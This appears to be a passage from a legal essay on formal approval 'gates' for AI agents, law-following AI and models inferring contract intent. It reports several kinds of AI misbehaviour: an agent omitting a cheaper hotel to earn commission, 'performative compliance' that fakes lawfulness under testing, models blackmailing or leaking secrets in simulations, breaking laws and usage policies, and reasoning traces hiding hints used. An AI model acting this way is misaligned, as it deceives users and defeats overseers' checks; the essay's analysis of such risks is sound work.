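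A gate that displays the payee and the amount from the payment itself removes some of the agent's influence, but the agent still decides which options the user sees. Suppose an AI travel agent shows its user three hotels, at $280, $300 and $320 a night, but leaves out a suitable one at $190 because that hotel pays no commission to the agent's developer. The user approves the $280 room with her fingerprint. Everything on the screen is true and her approval is valid, but she would have chosen differently if she had seen the full list.

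Kolt discusses requiring agents to disclose conflicts of interest, and possibly presuming that an agent is disloyal until it justifies its actions. In the hotel example, a record of all the search results would probably help more than a justification, because the agent would write the justification itself. Users wouldn't want to read the record before every booking, so it would serve mainly as evidence in a later dispute.

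### Cheap rules and too many acts

An operator can give an agent the complete rules of a gate in seconds and at almost no cost. This weakens the objection that strict form penalizes novices. It also changes a trade-off Kennedy describes, in which lawmakers have a reason to keep formalities general because people find many narrow rules hard to learn. His example is Samuel Williston's version of the parol evidence rule, which governs when courts may look beyond a written contract. Williston's version has one test for whether the document is complete, another for whether it is final, and exceptions for fraud and duress. Kennedy finds it hard to imagine a layperson trying to master it.

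An agent can read all of this before every transaction. A gate's operator could therefore replace a single $5,000 limit with separate limits for rent, refunds and new suppliers, and stop fewer genuine payments without confusing the agents. Someone would still have to decide whether a borderline payment counts as a refund.

Agents that know the rules do not help everyone equally. A retired man's agent may know that a purchase requires approval on his registered phone, but he can't approve it if he has lost the phone. People who negotiate with an agent may be worse off, because a company's agent would always know what makes a deal binding and could exploit thousands of people at once who don't. Requiring the agent to explain this before negotiations begin would prevent much of the harm.

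The number of transactions is a bigger problem. People sign a will a few times in their lives. The purchasing agent in Hoffman's example completed 12,000 transactions over a weekend, and reviewing each one for a minute would take a manager 200 hours. Kolt quotes other legal scholars on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could keep up, but they can fail in the same ways.

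When there are too many acts to formalize each one, the law can attach the formality to the authority to act instead. A business can sign one contract with a supplier and then place a thousand orders under it by telephone. A payment mandate for an absent customer works in much the same way. But the broader the authority, the less the signer has specified about each act. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Even if the user signed that instruction with unbreakable cryptography, it wouldn't specify which products the agent may sell or how it may advertise them, so the agent would have to decide nearly everything itself.

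### Agents that judge the law for themselves

If agents have to use judgment anyway, developers could try to make that judgment good enough to rely on. This is the idea behind law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse to act illegally even when their principals order it. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on the ability of language models to read statutes and court decisions, keep up with changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would impose duties on the agents without giving them rights.

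The preprint of *Law-Following AI* would let agents take some legal risk and does not call for them to obey every law. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their principals. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

Legal judgment can catch abuses that a formality can't. Suppose an official with valid credentials tells a government's AI agent to open the tax file of a political opponent. A gate that checks only authority would let the request through, but a law-following agent would refuse because the purpose is illegal. The proposal for law-following agents does include a formal step before deployment. In some high-stakes settings, an agent would first need a minimum score on a test of law-following. This is closer to a driving licence than to a signature, since it certifies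 the agent once and leaves each later act to the agent's judgment.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not reliably follow the law by default, because no current method guarantees that a model will respect the constraints its developers intended. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which a misaligned agent could learn to look law-abiding during testing and then break the law once supervision weakened. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments with 16 models in simulated companies, explicit instructions not to use blackmail or leak secrets reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may find a loophole, while one that follows the spirit needs the moral and social judgment that the proposal was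 meant to avoid.

Pretending to accept the rules helps an agent less against a gate than in a licensing test. An agent that only pretends to accept that it needs a signature from the finance director's phone still has to get the signature. It could deceive the director, but it would have to fool someone each time, whereas it may have to pass a licensing test only once.

Newer evidence suggests that knowing the law does not ensure that models comply with it. The Aithos Foundation tested models in simulated European businesses (*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, 2026). In one scenario, an executive's assistant had to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. Without special instructions, the models complied with EU law in 31% of runs on average. The researchers then told the models which laws applied, supplied the text and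 gave worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose to only 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

As a commenter on the study pointed out, the business was also instructing the agent to take the illegal action, so the models had to choose between conflicting orders. The results therefore do not show that agents break the law unprompted. But law-following AI is meant to handle cases where a principal gives an unlawful order. The study also measured how often models broke their own developers' usage policies, and the rate ranged from 79% of runs for Grok 4.3 to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8. AI judges produced these scores without manual correction, but a gap this wide suggests that developers can do a lot to improve compliance.

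Human agents also use judgment, and the law lets them do so without a formality for most acts. Kolt explains why the usual reasons for trusting them may fail with AI. Bonuses and fines do not motivate software that has no desire for money, and giving it one would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Monitoring can reveal a problem without preventing it. A principal can switch an AI agent off, but that may be expensive if a business depends on it. Often the agent is also not competent at an unfamiliar task, which no penalty would fix. Desai and Riedl have similar doubts. A gate does not depend on incentives, monitoring or dismissal, so in this respect the case for requiring formalities is stronger for AI agents than for human ones.

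### Models that infer what people meant

Formalities are also appealing largely because it is hard to find out what people intended. Language models may be making this easier. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts and hid a negotiated term, usually one about what should happen if a particular event occurred. They then described such an event and asked ordinary people, lawyers and language models to predict the missing term from the rest of the contract. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

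The accuracy of this judgment matters more than its low cost. In the hypothetical break-even example, making judgment free would raise the threshold only from about $9,300 to about $9,500, whereas cutting its miss rate from 30% to 10% raised the threshold about twentyfold.

Arbel and Hoffman's results are weaker evidence about the requests that matter most to a gate. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but they were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than any human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. A model that relies on such expectations may accept a fraudulent invoice that looks ordinary or reject a genuine instruction that looks strange.

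Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the models either. When the researchers changed individual terms, the predictions moved in the direction the new wording implied. A good reader should respond this way, but it also means a thief who can edit the text can influence the result.

The method assumes that people wrote the contract, so its terms are evidence of what they wanted. This assumption fails when two AI agents write the contract. Agency law can settle whether the contract binds the principals, but not what a clause meant to a principal who never read it. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts might look for intent in the principal's instructions to the agent, but say that someone still has to develop the legal doctrine for this.

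If they are right, formalities may be most useful when people give agents instructions. Gulliver and Tilson thought people talk loosely about giving away property, and people talk to agents just as loosely. A manager might write 200 messages about finding a cheaper supplier, including "I'd sign almost anything to get out of this contract". The agent, or later a court, would have to work out which messages were instructions. A short signed statement of the agent's authority, stored where the agent cannot edit or condense it, would distinguish the manager's instructions from complaints.

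The agent's own account would be a poor substitute. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (June 2026), Hoffman considered whether courts could interpret an ambiguous contract using an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. But Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which models were given hints to the answers. In most settings, when a model used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning less than 20% of the time.

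### What to keep and what to drop

The basic mechanism still works despite all five objections. When an act depends on a step that the agent cannot perform, the agent's memory, motives and persuasiveness matter less. This works best when the question is whether the principal authorised something, and when a bank, registry or program can refuse to act without proof. Fuller's functions are still useful for deciding what that proof should do, although applying them to agents rests more on analogy than on research.

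Designers should not assume that consent makes an action safe for other people. An official's signature does not make it acceptable to open an opponent's tax file, but a gate that checks only for consent will approve the request. Designers should also drop two assumptions borrowed from the signing of wills, that the signer has seen the choices that matter and that there is time for a ceremony for each act. Courts can excuse a missing formality afterwards, but there is no equivalent remedy once a customer list has leaked.

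The law's traditional distrust of judgments about intent may not carry over to AI gates. It was reasonable when judges had to rely on interested witnesses and fading memories. A model with the full record may judge intent much better, or it may be reading a record that an attacker has altered. We can't learn from the history of wills which is more common, so operators will have to measure it on their own systems.
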